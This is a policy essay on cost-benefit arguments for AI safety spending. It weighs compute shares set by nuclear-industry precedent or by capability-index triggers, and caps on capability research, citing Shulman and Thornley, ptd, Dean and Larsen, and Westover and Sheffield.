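Some supporters of safety spending argue mainly from the huge number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use this argument. If preventing extinction protects trillions of future lives, a government should impose extreme costs on its present citizens for even a minuscule reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, which voters would not accept for long.

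They argue that saving people alive today is enough to justify the cost. Their assumptions are deliberately cautious: a life is worth $7 million, the catastrophe kills five ninths of the population, and the benefits arrive only after ten years and are discounted by 7% a year. Their package would still bring $646 billion in benefits and cost less than $400 billion. About 80% of the life-years it saves belong to Americans already alive.

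Under the same assumptions, the value at stake in the worked example drops from $3,400 trillion to $646 trillion, so each break-even fall becomes about five times as large. The program needs a fall of about 5 in 100,000 at a cost of $30 billion, 1 in 2,000 at $330 billion, and 1 in 200 at $3.3 trillion. A fall of 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500, is still large enough at the first two costs but not at the third. Present lives can therefore justify the program on cautious assumptions, unless the delayed capabilities are extremely valuable.

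Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what their package achieves is a judgment, and they admit they can't fully defend it in the space they have. Their argument is stronger on the value of lives than on the effectiveness of the spending, and the worked example has the same weakness.

People may also object that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted respondents to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when respondents were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

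Shulman and Thornley would let governments count concern for humanity's distant future at whatever citizens are willing to pay for it. If each American would pay $5 a year, the total is $1.65 billion a year, or about $2.5 billion over the 18 months of the worked example. That would increase what the government could justify spending by 8% of the cheapest version's cost. Counting one future generation in full would instead triple the value at stake. The $330 billion program already passes by a wide margin in the main case, so the choice between these methods makes little difference to whether it passes and more difference to how large it should be.

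The chance of other catastrophes lowers the value of preventing this one, since someone who survives AI may still die in a nuclear war. For people alive today, the effect is small. Using published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk of a global catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. Even if that whole risk remained, it would reduce the years a person can expect to live over the next 40 years by about 4%. The same risk would make survival over thousands of years very unlikely, so arguments that depend on the distant future work only if the risk later falls.

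### Shares set by precedent or by a trigger

Most proposals for how much compute should go to safety don't come from a cost-benefit calculation. For example, ptd proposes that companies commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as capabilities grow. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, after finding that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost.

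The 205-point figure comes from comparing the Binance theft with the Chernobyl disaster. ptd notes that the strongest public model scored 169 when the theft happened, and assumes that the danger doubles with every five points. Chernobyl caused about 120 to 230 times as much damage as the theft, which is roughly seven or eight doublings. On that assumption, AI would be dangerous enough to cause a Chernobyl-sized loss at a score of 203 to 208.

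ptd calls the assumption about doubling heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it completely. If the danger doubled every ten points, the trigger would be at about 238 to 248. If it doubled every three, it would be at about 190 to 193. The starting point is also a single theft, whose size depended on how much money one exchange held and how well it protected it.

The nuclear share measures one industry's spending, mostly on equipment that protects a particular plant, without measuring how much risk each dollar removes. That amount could be very different for AI research. A fixed share also becomes more expensive as compute budgets grow, whether or not the danger grows with them.

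The risk of an accident like Chernobyl, which ptd uses to set the trigger, can't justify spending 25% of compute on safety research. Raising the share from 5% to 25% would cost $60 billion over 18 months if companies bought the chips at current prices and total compute stayed the same. To justify that cost, the program would have to lower the chance of a $700 billion accident by almost nine percentage points. If the compute came from capability research, the delay of about three months would cost $770 billion, more than the accident itself. The same program would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by only about 0.02 percentage points. So 25% may be a reasonable share, but only because of dangers much larger than Chernobyl.

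ptd's main argument is political. The post describes 25% as obviously not enough and compares it unfavorably with plans that would limit research compute to below 20%, but considers it achievable and hopes it would set a precedent for a more sophisticated pause. This is a good reason to start with a modest commitment. The first steps of a program are usually the most valuable per dollar, and companies would learn how to measure and audit the share before it became expensive.

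Companies can also agree to a trigger before it costs them anything, and they never have to pay if capabilities stop improving. But 205 points may be a late trigger. ptd cites a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts at around 210, which is only one doubling of danger above 205 on ptd's own scale. Since early safety research does better in Gan's model, a series of smaller increases starting at lower scores would probably work better than a single jump near the end. Companies would also have an incentive to delay testing their strongest models, so an outside evaluator would have to decide when they had reached the trigger.

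Dean and Larsen estimate that their proposed cap on capability research would cause a delay of about a year. If all new capabilities arrived a year late, and those capabilities would add 10% to US output, the delay would cost about $3.1 trillion. To justify that cost, the cap would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. Since Dean and Larsen think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, most of that reduction would have to come from what governments set up during the year.

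Any fixed share also needs a definition of capability research that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. They would also ignore activities that use very little compute. If safety and capability research prove too hard to tell apart, they suggest that narrow safety work could lose its exemption and count toward the capability total. A cap on capability research would still work under that rule, but a 25% minimum for safety research would not, because auditors would have no separate category of safety work to measure.
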